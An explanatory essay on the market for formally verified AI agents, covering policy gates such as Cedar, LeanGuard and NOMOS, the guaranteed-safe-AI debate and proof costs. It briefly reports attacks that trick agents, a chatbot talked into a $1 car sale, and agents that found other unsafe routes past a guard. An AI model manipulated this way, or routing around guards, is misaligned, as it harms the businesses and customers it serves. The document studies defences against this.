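# Will buyers pay for verified AI agents? What would make provable correctness a purchasing criterion

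## What a verified AI agent is and who might buy one

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking. A verified AI agent comes with a machine-checked mathematical proof that a stated property of its actions, or of the software around it, always holds. Formal verification, the technique behind such proofs, is decades old. Engineers have used it on an operating system kernel and a compiler, but its use on agents is recent.

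Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveys 30 widely used products that meet four criteria: they work with little supervision, pursue goals that take several steps, change things outside the chat window, and handle a range of tasks. A program that only handles refunds for one shop would fail the last criterion, but it still acts through tools, and the same questions about proof apply to it.

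They arise now because agents do so much work. In the thesis for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Nora Ammann (2026) writes that agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months, and that the ability to check it has not kept pace.

### What a proof adds to a thousand passed tests

Suppose an online shop has one rule, that no customer may get back more than the price paid for an order. A programmer writes a refund program that pays any request no larger than the order's price. The shop tests it with a single refund request on each of a thousand different orders, and the program passes every test. Then a customer who paid $100 asks for $60 back, and a week later asks for $60 again. Each request is below the price, so the program pays both, and the customer gets back $120.

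The fix is to keep a running total of refunds. If p is the price, r the amount already refunded, and a the new request, the program now pays only if r + a ≤ p, and then adds a to r. This ensures that r never exceeds p. The total starts at zero, which cannot be more than the price. A refused request leaves r unchanged, and a paid one raises it to r + a, which the program has just checked against p. So the total stays within the price after each request, and this proof covers any number of requests of any size without listing them. The same proof fails for the faulty program at the payment check, where the bug is, because a ≤ p does not imply r + a ≤ p.

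The specification is the exact statement of what the program must or must not do (here, that r ≤ p for every order at all times). Proofs about real software can run to many thousands of lines, too many for a person to check reliably, so a proof checker verifies them instead. This small deterministic program accepts or rejects each step regardless of who or what wrote it, which matters more now that language models write proofs. The computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it does no harm if a model invents nonsense, since the checker will reject the proof and the model can try again.

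A valid proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and the specification itself may be wrong. If the shop had written that no *single* refund may exceed the price, the first program would have met the rule, the proof would have been valid, and the customer would still have had the $120. *10 Misconceptions about Formal Methods*, a newsletter essay by a consultant in the field, explains that this is why specialists talk about conformance to a specification and leave the word "correct" to the client. The proof also relies on assumptions about the systems around the program, which may be false. If the database holds the wrong price, the program compares r with the wrong limit, and if a second program also issues refunds, r leaves out some of the money that was refunded. The buyer is therefore guaranteed only the proved property, and only while the assumptions hold.

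The same essay concedes that thorough testing and careful review can leave a team "99% sure it's 100% correct", often for less money than a proof. A good tester would probably have thought of the double refund. Proof is worth paying for where errors in cases nobody thought of are expensive.

All this concerned a few lines of ordinary code, not the language model that decides when to call the refund program. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises customers to treat the model as an untrusted actor, because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance and an attacker can slip instructions into the text it reads. But the model can move money only through tools, so a proof about the software between the model and its tools (such as a policy gate that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules) covers whatever the model attempts through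 them.

### Four things sold as "verified"

Sellers already attach the word to agents, and mostly they mean something else by it.

Sometimes "verified" refers to an agent's identity. Visa (2025) introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol under which an approved shopping agent signs its messages cryptographically, so that a merchant can tell it from a malicious bot. Visa also vets the partners whose agents act for consumers, through a companion process it calls "Know Your Agent." These checks identify the agent to the merchant, but a correctly signed agent can still buy the wrong thing.

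Proof that a given model produced an output is easier to confuse with proof of behaviour, because it involves real mathematics. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes the method. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters, and sends each answer with a proof that the committed model computed it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the parameters. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this for complete outputs of two language models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3, at about 174 and 86 tokens (word fragments) a minute. Checking took between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over many machines raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute. Such a proof would help a customer who suspects the provider of quietly substituting a cheaper model. It would show the shop that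 the right model approved the second $60, but not whether the model should have approved it.

A company can also have its processes certified. The best-known standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which its publisher, ISO (2023), describes as a way to manage AI risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certificate shows buyers that the seller has policies and procedures for governing its AI. AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to assessing the product itself. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sellers earn it through an annual review of their controls and quarterly red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent to try to make it misbehave. This provides evidence about the agent's behaviour, but only from a sample of attacks, so it has the same limit as the thousand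 tests.

Only proof of a behavioural property would have stopped the second $60. From here on, "verified agent" means an agent with that kind of proof.

### The possible buyers and what they can see

Five kinds of buyer might care whether an agent is verified. Consumers use agents to shop, book and search. Firms deploy them, as the shop does, and answer to their own customers for the results. Makers of regulated products, such as medical devices, may build an agent into a product that an authority must approve before sale. Governments buy agents for their own offices and also write the rules under which others buy. Insurers don't run the agent, but they price the losses it may cause, and a lower premium could make a guarantee worth money to whoever pays that premium. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) predicts that the demand for independent evidence will affect banks, hospitals, government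 agencies, defence organisations and operators of critical infrastructure most. The list is plausible, but it is a forecast rather than a record of purchases.

These buyers differ widely in what they can observe before they pay. A consumer sees the advertisement, the price and other people's reviews. A firm can run a trial and send the seller a questionnaire, and a manufacturer can also have its engineers review the supplier's documents. A government can require bidders to disclose information. An insurer has the applicant's answers but little claims history, because the product is so new.

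Buyers often can't find public information about an agent's safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no public information about third-party testing. Business agents had the most information missing, 66% of items compared with 44% for chat products, although business buyers presumably have the most to lose. Sellers of business agents publish process certificates instead. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets companies build their own agents, lists several certificates and reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but it gives neither the method nor the results. The survey dates from the end of 2025 and used almost only public sources, so a large customer that signs a confidentiality agreement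 may well see more.

Even that customer has a problem, because several companies usually help make an agent. One trains the model, another builds the agent on it, and a third deploys it. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use Breeze, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the survey team's summary, concludes that no single party bears clear responsibility. This affects demand because it is unclear which of the three would pay for a proof.

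### Adverse selection

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) is economists' standard account of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car ought to be sold, but buyers cannot tell one car from another, so all of them sell at one price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so no sensible buyer pays $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better cars among those still on offer withdraw them, and the average falls again. At any price p, the average car is worth p/2 to its owner and ¾p to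 a buyer, which is always less than the price, so nothing sells. Adverse selection is this loss of good products from a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and will not pay extra for them. Akerlof chose the numbers to make this an extreme case. With less extreme numbers, some lower-quality cars would still sell.

Akerlof also listed institutions that arise to counter buyers' uncertainty about quality: guarantees, brand names, chains, and licences or diplomas. Each either gives the buyer some evidence of quality or penalises the seller for a bad product.

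Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, applies the argument to AI agents. The protocols that agents use to find and hire one another let a seller list what an agent can do and how to call it, but have no field for how often it succeeds. A reliable agent and one whose maker overclaims therefore have identical advertisements, and the reliable agent's maker earns no return on the money spent on reliability. Trying the agent first offers limited protection, since the provider can change the model behind the listing the following week. The paper presents a model and no new measurements, so it shows how such a market could fail but not whether this one is failing.

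In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people a series of judgements to make, such as whether a hotel review was genuine, and let them delegate each one to an AI system from a pool of ten. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, or "lemons", 15%. Without any information about quality, people used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when lemons were common. A label showing accuracy on a test improved their choices, even though some lemons also passed the test. People who could see exactly which systems were good avoided the lemons, but they delegated only about 58% of their decisions to the good systems and gave up roughly a fifth of what they could have earned. Only 30 people were in that group and the stakes were pennies, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that buyers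 who can see quality will buy it.

Proofs could reduce adverse selection if buyers read the specifications, because a checker will reject any proof that an agent follows a rule it actually breaks. The seller of a bad agent can still prove that it follows some other rule that nobody cares about, and a buyer who does not read specifications will see the same "verified" label on good and bad agents.

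### When a proof decides a purchase

A purchasing criterion is a feature that buyers use to choose between products. Buyers can treat proof of an agent's correctness as a criterion in three ways. They may require it and reject any agent without it, whatever the price. They may score it, so that it earns points that a cheaper or more capable rival can outweigh. Or they may pay extra for it. A buyer may also require a proof without paying extra for it. If a government requires one and every bidder has it, the proof has determined who could bid but may add nothing to the price, so the requirement may benefit the government more than investors in the company that makes the proofs.

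The question is whether proof of a behavioural property will reach any of these strengths, and with which buyers. Kleppmann gives two reasons why it mostly has not for ordinary software. For most systems, the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, and users bear the cost of the bugs while the developer would have to pay for the proofs. Kleppmann expects AI to make proofs so cheap that verification becomes mainstream. That would remove the first reason but not the second, because a seller whose customers absorb the losses has little incentive to supply even a cheap proof until they ask for one.

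The first step is to find a property that someone can prove and that a buyer would miss if it failed. The second is to compare the cost of the proof with the loss it prevents. If the proof is worth buying, the next question is whether competing sellers would offer it unprompted. Other markets are the best check on any theory about that, including those where buyers pay for proof and those where verified software found few takers. A purchasing department also has to be able to read and check what it is offered. Insurers, courts and regulators may create demand where buyers alone would not. The final question is who is paying now, and how much of the money in the field comes from customers and how much from investors.

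## Choosing a property of the agent that can be proved

Nobody knows how to prove that the language model inside an agent will always choose well, so a seller has to find something else to prove. A guarantee could cover the model, the policy gate that checks each action, the tools that carry it out, or code the agent writes as it goes. A property that is hopeless to prove for one of these layers may take only a few lines of proof for another.

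### The model

Engineers have proved properties of neural networks, but mostly of small ones with well-defined inputs. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each network had 300 neurons and took five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so a condition like "the other aircraft is far away and slow" was easy to state exactly.

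A language model is hard to verify partly because it has billions of parameters. It also takes text as input, so to prove that it never approves an undeserved refund, someone would have to define "undeserved" for every message a customer could type. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents, and found no system that gives a formal guarantee for an agent's whole plan.

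### The policy gate

Amazon's policy gate, AgentCore Policy, works inside a gateway that the agent's tool calls pass through. Administrators write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for deciding who may do what. Cedar's rules are easy to analyse because the language has no loops and stores nothing between requests.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* works through a refund agent. In plain words, the rule is that the agent may only issue refunds under $1,000. In Cedar, with the names shortened, it becomes:

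```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };
```

"Principal" means whoever makes the request, and this rule does not restrict who that is. The next two lines name the refund tool and the gateway, and the last line sets the limit. If the agent requests a $500 refund, the rule matches and the tool runs. If it requests $2,000, the rule does not match, and the gateway refuses the call because it denies everything that no rule permits. Even if a customer persuades the model that a $2,000 refund is fair, the gateway still refuses the call, because it checks the amount in the call and not the conversation.

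Administrators can also write rules that forbid a call, and a matching "forbid" always overrides a "permit". Anyone can see what the agent may do under one rule, but fifty rules interact, so it helps to have software check them. Cedar's analysis tool translates the rules into a mathematical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. To check that no refund of $1,000 or more can get through, the solver looks for an amount that is both below $1,000, as the rule requires, and at least $1,000. No such amount exists, which proves the limit holds for every possible request. If someone later adds a rule that permits any refund to platinum customers, the solver will find a counterexample, such as a $1,000 refund to a platinum customer.

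AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports a proof in Lean that this translation is correct. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. If the analysis confirms a property, the property holds for every request. If it reports a violation, at least one possible request violates the property.

AgentCore runs some of these checks whenever an administrator attaches rules to a gateway. AWS gives the example of a refund rule for customers whose tier is both gold and platinum. No customer has two tiers, so the rule can never permit anything, and its author presumably meant "or". In another example, one rule permits gold customers' refunds below $100, but a second forbids their refunds below $500, so the first has no effect. The tool can also compare two versions of a rule set. In one comparison, an administrator adds a condition to the exception in a discount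 rule. The analysis shows that the new version permits more than the old one, although the change looks like a restriction. An order for 73 limited-edition items, for example, now gets the discount.

These checks can't show whether a sensible rule is the one its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less" but writes it in Cedar as less than 500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. Both versions would pass the checks for contradictions.

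The program that applies the rules could have bugs too. AWS has verified Cedar's specification in Lean, but it tests the production code against that specification and has not proved that the two always agree.

### Rules that depend on the past

The $1,000 limit would not have stopped the customer who paid $100 and got $60 back twice, because each request was under the limit. The shop also can't write the rule it needs in Cedar on this gateway. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a rule can read only the caller's identity and the inputs of the current call, so it can't look up the price paid or the refunds already made. The agent could pass the price as an input, but then the untrusted model would supply the number meant to limit it.

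In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on what the agent did earlier. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a transfer only to an account the agent looked up within the past hour, so the agent can't send money to an account number it made up. The same pattern could tie a refund to the price an order lookup returned. Another rule adds up recent transfers and blocks any transfer that would bring the total to a set limit.

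Rules about running totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a $5,000 cap that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requests, the third brings the total to $6,000 and the gateway refuses it. The two rules differ by only one word, but Cedar's analysis can't help here because it doesn't work on conditions about the past. AWS made Dogwood a separate language for that reason.

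Dogwood would not have caught the second $60 either, because the customer came back a week later. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours, and only within one session. The caller also chooses the session's identifier, so a caller can reset the total by starting a new session.

### LeanGuard

A research system from November 2026 has a proof that covers rules about the past. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote both the rules and the gate in Lean. The gate admits a call under this condition:

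allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no error occurs)

LeanGuard considers only the rules that apply to the call. A permit places the call in an authorised class. A requirement adds a condition, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange, and a forbid blocks the call. The last condition deals with missing data. If the gate can't read an order's status, LeanGuard treats the gap as an error and refuses the call. Otherwise, a rule such as "the order is not cancelled" might default to true.

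The soundness theorem guarantees that, for every policy and every history of earlier calls, any call the gate allows satisfies the formula above, under a separately written definition of what each rule means. This rules out bugs in how the gate evaluates its rules. The agent also can't cause a change that the policy denies, however badly the model behaves, provided that the facts the gate reads match the real state of the systems behind it and that every call that matters passes through the gate.

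The researchers did some work to make the first assumption hold. The gate takes its facts from the company's database and its own log, so the model's output alone can't satisfy a rule that requires the customer's agreement. The gate also logs each approved call before the tool runs, which prevents the problem with the three simultaneous transfers. But the theorem does not cover the step that turns a conversation into a record of consent. In the tests, another language model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen and made mistakes, including an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit.

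For the main test, the team wrote 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, covering 43 tools for retail, airline and telecom customer service. Five Qwen models of at most 27 billion parameters each attempted 278 tasks. Without the gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 attempts. With the gate, they executed none. Because the gate is built to block forbidden calls, the more useful result is its effect on task success. When the agents received explanations for refused calls, overall success fell from 72.7% to 70.9%, a difference that may be due to chance, although success on retail tasks fell by about eight percentage points. Without explanations, overall success fell to 68.9%.

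LeanGuard reduced the agent's usefulness much more on a second benchmark, in which attackers try to trick the agent. It cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had deployed the agent as read-only, with permission to look at records but not change them. About half of the tasks it lost were medical ones in which the gate refused to register the patient. Most of the rest needed a booking, a trade, an email or some other change that nobody had authorised. In travel, finance and legal work, the agent completed no legitimate tasks. No direct attacks succeeded there either, which is easy to achieve with an agent that can't change anything.

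Telecom was the exception because its tasks rarely required changes. Legitimate success stayed at about 75% while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. A buyer who sees only the security figures can't tell these two situations apart.

Some attacks need no tool call. In all 289 attacks that got past LeanGuard, the harm was in what the agent said, such as a misquoted bill, a request for card details under a false pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. Among the benchmark's customer-service and travel attacks that are scored on text alone, LeanGuard reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%. A vendor that checks only an agent's actions therefore can't make promises about what the agent tells people.

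Dantas and colleagues describe a worse result from an earlier study of agents that carry out transactions. A guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Nobody had replicated this when their survey appeared, but it suggests that a specification should name the bad outcome ("the customer gets back more than the price") and not just one way of reaching it.

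### Compiling a company's written policy

Sankar and colleagues had a language model draft their rules and then corrected them by hand, which would be slow for a company with hundreds of pages of policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) automates more of the work. A language model reads the policy document five times and proposes rules from a fixed vocabulary of conditions. Ordinary software then checks each proposal against the list of available tools and keeps only the rules that most of the five readings produced.

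The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail rules because those rules could not work as written. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool before authentication, including the two that perform it, so the agent could never use any tool. The software repaired the rule by exempting those two.

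Some bad rules pass such checks. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

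With the finished gate, the share of state-changing calls that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The starting figures aren't comparable with LeanGuard's 28 attempts in 1,390, because Yu and colleagues used a different model and count calls rather than attempts. They also count missing customer confirmations, which Sankar and colleagues could not check after the fact.

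NOMOS doesn't use a prover or provide a theorem. It rules out a list of known defects in each rule separately, but two rules that pass can still block each other. An agent constrained by NOMOS is therefore not verified in the sense used here, though many buyers might find it good enough, especially since each rule stays linked to the policy sentence it came from. Like LeanGuard, NOMOS can make an agent less useful. On a set of workplace-chat tasks, 15 of 105 attacks had been getting through. One repair stopped all 15 but cut success on legitimate tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%.

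Rules checked by a solver still need reliable facts. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to check a whole rule set before deployment. But while the agent works, a language model still supplies some of the facts the rules depend on, such as whether a value came from an untrusted source. If the model gets that wrong, a correctly verified rule can allow the wrong call.

### The tools

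The gate decides whether a tool runs, but not what the tool then does. Methods for proving properties of tools are well established, because a tool is ordinary software. The proof that refunds never exceed the price was about one such tool, the refund program. The rule belongs there because the program has access to the price and every earlier refund, whichever agent or session made it.

None of the gates above comes with a proof about the tools behind it. For the attack benchmark, Sankar and colleagues relied on hand-reviewed descriptions of 199 tools and what each one changes. The gate blocked 5,792 calls because it could not determine what they would do, and nearly half of those were general shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The choice of tools therefore affects what a seller can promise. An agent that can move money only through a function that takes an order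 number and an amount is much easier to guarantee than one with a command line.

### Code the agent writes

Coding agents are hard to control with a gate, because one approved call to run a program may set off a thousand actions. *Return of the Theorem* (Meijer, 2026) proposes that the agent write its whole plan as a program in a simple logical language, so that a solver can check it against the company's rules before anything runs.

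The talk's example is a car dealer's chatbot that a customer talked into selling a car for $1. Under the proposal, the agent's plan defines a set of possible deals, each with a customer, a model and a price. The dealer's rules define the set of acceptable deals, with a minimum price for each model. The solver searches for a possible deal that is not acceptable. When it finds the $1 sale, the system discards the plan and the agent writes another. Meijer gives examples but no measurements, and acknowledges that companies would first have to write their business rules in formal logic.

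Language models can prove short programs correct when someone gives them the specification. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) found that off-the-shelf models did this for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language built for verification, and 27% in Lean. Models have improved a good deal since then. But agents often write programs for one-off jobs that nobody has a specification for. General prohibitions are more promising because they apply to any program, whatever its purpose. One of Meijer's prohibitions is that nothing typed on the keyboard may reach the web.

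### Guaranteed safe AI

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro hope to prove far more than this. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), they argue that proof is the only way to reliably control AI that is as capable as people. They would use AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as code that a prover can handle. They also want hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that the program meets human requirements.

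David Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The framework has a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty.

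The refund agent's world model is little more than a table of prices and payments, but the model for an AI that designs drugs would have to predict what a molecule does inside a human body. Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models like that. A proof is about symbols, so proving something about the physical world requires laws detailed enough to predict the outcome and accurate data on the starting conditions. Both are missing for biology and human behaviour, and Dickson does not expect AI to supply them soon. He adds that a customer could not confirm such a guarantee by running a proof checker, because the guarantee would depend on the physical state of the equipment, which someone would have to keep inspecting.

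Defenders of the programme answer that they do not need a complete model. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied to critics in 2025 that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that the work can begin in narrow areas where good models exist. A proof can also cover a barrier without modelling the world beyond it. For example, a DNA synthesiser could refuse any order without an approved signature. Proving that it does so takes no knowledge of biology, although someone would still need that knowledge to decide which orders to approve.

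Dickson seems to be right about most physical outcomes. The objection is much weaker against a rule about database entries, which software controls completely. It still has some force there, because LeanGuard's first assumption is a small world model. If a warehouse worker marks a parcel as returned while the customer still has it, the gate will allow the refund and the proof will still be valid.

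### A test for a property worth selling

To be provable, a property has to be stated in terms of actions and records, as in "refunds never exceed the price paid" rather than "the agent treats customers fairly." Every relevant action should also pass through a check that uses facts from a source the model can't alter. Otherwise, the proof will rest on an assumption that an attacker can break.

Whether buyers will pay for an agent with a proven property depends on what a breach would cost them and whether the agent can still do its job while satisfying it. The properties below differ in both respects.

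| Property | Can someone prove it? | Would a buyer miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets back more than the price paid | Yes, in the refund program | Yes, because every breach loses money |
| The agent sends money only to accounts on the customer's record | Yes, at the gate, if the record is reliable | Yes |
| The agent never changes any record | Yes, at the gate | Only if its work is answering enquiries |
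| No two of the gate's rules contradict each other | Yes, with a solver, for rules about single calls | Hardly, because consistent rules can still permit the wrong thing |
| The agent never gives harmful medical advice | No, because nobody can define it exactly and the harm is in the words | Yes, badly |

Sellers may be tempted to choose the third and fourth properties because they are easy to prove and sound impressive. A buyer can guard against this by asking for an example of a call the agent would have made without the guarantee, and what it would have cost.

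## Comparing the cost of a proof with the loss it prevents

A buyer who knows what a breach would cost can compare that with the price of preventing it. Until recently, proofs cost so much that few buyers needed to make the comparison.

### The cost of writing a proof

The usual example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what other software on a machine may do. Kleppmann reports that as of 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines. Each line of code therefore took about half a working day and 23 lines of proof. At that rate, a 200-line refund program would take 100 working days, or $100,000 if an expert costs $1,000 a day. The real cost would be lower because a kernel is much harder to verify than a refund program, but a shop that occasionally loses $20 to a double refund would not pay even $10,000.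 Kleppmann also guesses that only a few hundred people in the world know how to write such proofs.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published verification results on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model, Claude, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), written for software engineers, presents the work as a sign that a technique "too expensive for almost everyone" was becoming affordable.

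All the libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Each fuzz test enters a library at one point, such as the function that reads a file. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of the 239 entry points, that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if something its author thought impossible happens). The proof covers every input under 64 MB, including those that fuzzing never tries.

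The method left little for people to write. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the team automatically converted the existing fuzz tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq, a proof system comparable to Lean. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

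Token prices give a rough idea of what such a proof costs. Assume that a line of proof takes ten tokens and that the model writes each line once. A 600,000-line proof is then 6 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5*), so the finished text would cost $120, and all 180 million lines would cost $36,000. The actual cost must be higher, because a model also reads the code, rereads its own work and discards failed attempts. Even if this extra work multiplied the cost by 50, one proof would still cost only $6,000, as much as six days of work by the expert mentioned above. This estimate excludes the labor of the people who developed the method, and the study lists fifteen authors.

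The work was useful before any proof was finished. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, OpenNET reports. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes outside the memory set aside for it, which attackers can often use to take control.

The guarantee is narrow. A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing, and the refund program that paid $60 twice exited normally both times. The proofs don't cover multithreaded programs, code loaded from shared libraries at startup, or hardware faults. They also assume a RISC-V processor, while most servers use x86 chips, which are harder to describe mathematically. The restriction to RISC-V may be temporary. Eight days later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers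 a complete x86 program running on Linux, produced using frontier models with guidance from human experts.

Some of the Anthropic work went beyond crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of how Python behaves. To check that description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and the ordinary one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the rest were known edge cases. The proof did not remove the cost of testing, because it could not show that the formal description matched the real Python.

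### Costs that cheap proofs leave in place

The specification cost almost nothing in the fuzzing study because the tests already existed and "does not crash" means the same thing for every program. A shop's refund policy has no ready-made specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get cheaper, the bottleneck moves to specifying what the software should do and modelling it properly. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells this expertise and benefits if it is scarce, but their example is a good one. The head of Anthropic's coding product had Opus 5.5 translate a software kit into Lean and got 16 bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They write that this is excellent value as bug-finding but doesn't yet show whether the code is correct.

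The largest specification effort so far gives some idea of how much reading is involved. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports proofs of the main security properties of Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol, for the machine code of its reference implementation. AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote the 6.5 million lines of proof on their own. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description, which the checker does not verify. An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance. Anyone who wants to know what the proofs guarantee has to read all 26,000 lines or trust someone who has. At 100 lines an hour, one careful reading takes about 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. The next product could reuse the processor description but would need mostly new specifications.

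A refund policy is far smaller. LeanGuard needed only 583 lines for 45 rules, but a person had to correct them, which requires knowing what the company meant by each rule. The company pays for that work again whenever the policy changes. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60, a model can redo the proof overnight, but an employee still has to confirm that the new rule matches what the company intends. Proofs about compiled code need redoing even more often, since almost any change to the program produces different machine instructions.

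Amazon's policy gate costs next to nothing to run. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced its general release on 3 March 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists a fee of $0.000025 for each request the gate checks. For an agent that takes 200,000 actions a year, the checks would cost $5, plus $1 for passing the calls through the gateway. The service also translates rules written in ordinary English into Cedar for $0.13 per thousand tokens, so a 20,000-token description of a company's policy costs $2.60. These fees are too low to put anyone off using a gate, and sellers of verified gates will have to compete with them.

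Blocking legitimate work can cost much more than the fee, and no price list includes that cost. AWS's pricing example assumes five tool calls per session, so 200,000 actions would be about 40,000 customer conversations. LeanGuard's success rate on retail tasks fell by about eight percentage points. If a shop saw the same drop, its staff would have to handle another 3,200 conversations a year. At $5 each, that would cost $16,000, several thousand times the fee.

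Proofs also still require paid experts, though for fewer hours. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes Claude Code, an early version of Anthropic's coding agent, completing many difficult proof steps but needing a specialist as its "project manager". DeepMind's provers now work unattended once someone has approved the specification. The specialist's work has therefore shifted towards the specification, which the customer must help with.

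### The optimists' case

Optimists about demand don't dispute these costs, but they expect much larger gains. The largest gain they cite is not having to check AI's work by hand, which older accounts of verification hardly considered.

Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that AI can write code much faster than people can review it, so review becomes the bottleneck. If the AI also proves that its code meets a specification, people can read the specification instead of the code, just as programmers today don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. Writing a specification takes expertise, but far less work than writing a proof by hand. Models could help by translating between formal and ordinary language. The translation might lose some subtleties, but Kleppmann considers this risk manageable. On this view, the main obstacle will soon be cultural, because engineers have spent decades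 learning that formal methods are impractical.

Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, adds a commercial reason. If every company can produce software almost instantly, none gains much by producing it faster, and companies are left to compete on whether their software works.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, goes furthest in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He calls verification "a catalyst", though it is usually treated as an added development cost, because checking takes up most of the time between finishing a product and selling it. Companies that write specialised code for new AI chips spend months on testing and qualification, which de Moura expects to shrink to hours if an AI writes the code and the proof together. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices spend years on certification, which could fall to weeks.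 Getting a product to market a year earlier may earn a buyer far more than the bugs would have cost, so this argument holds even for buyers whose losses from bugs are small.

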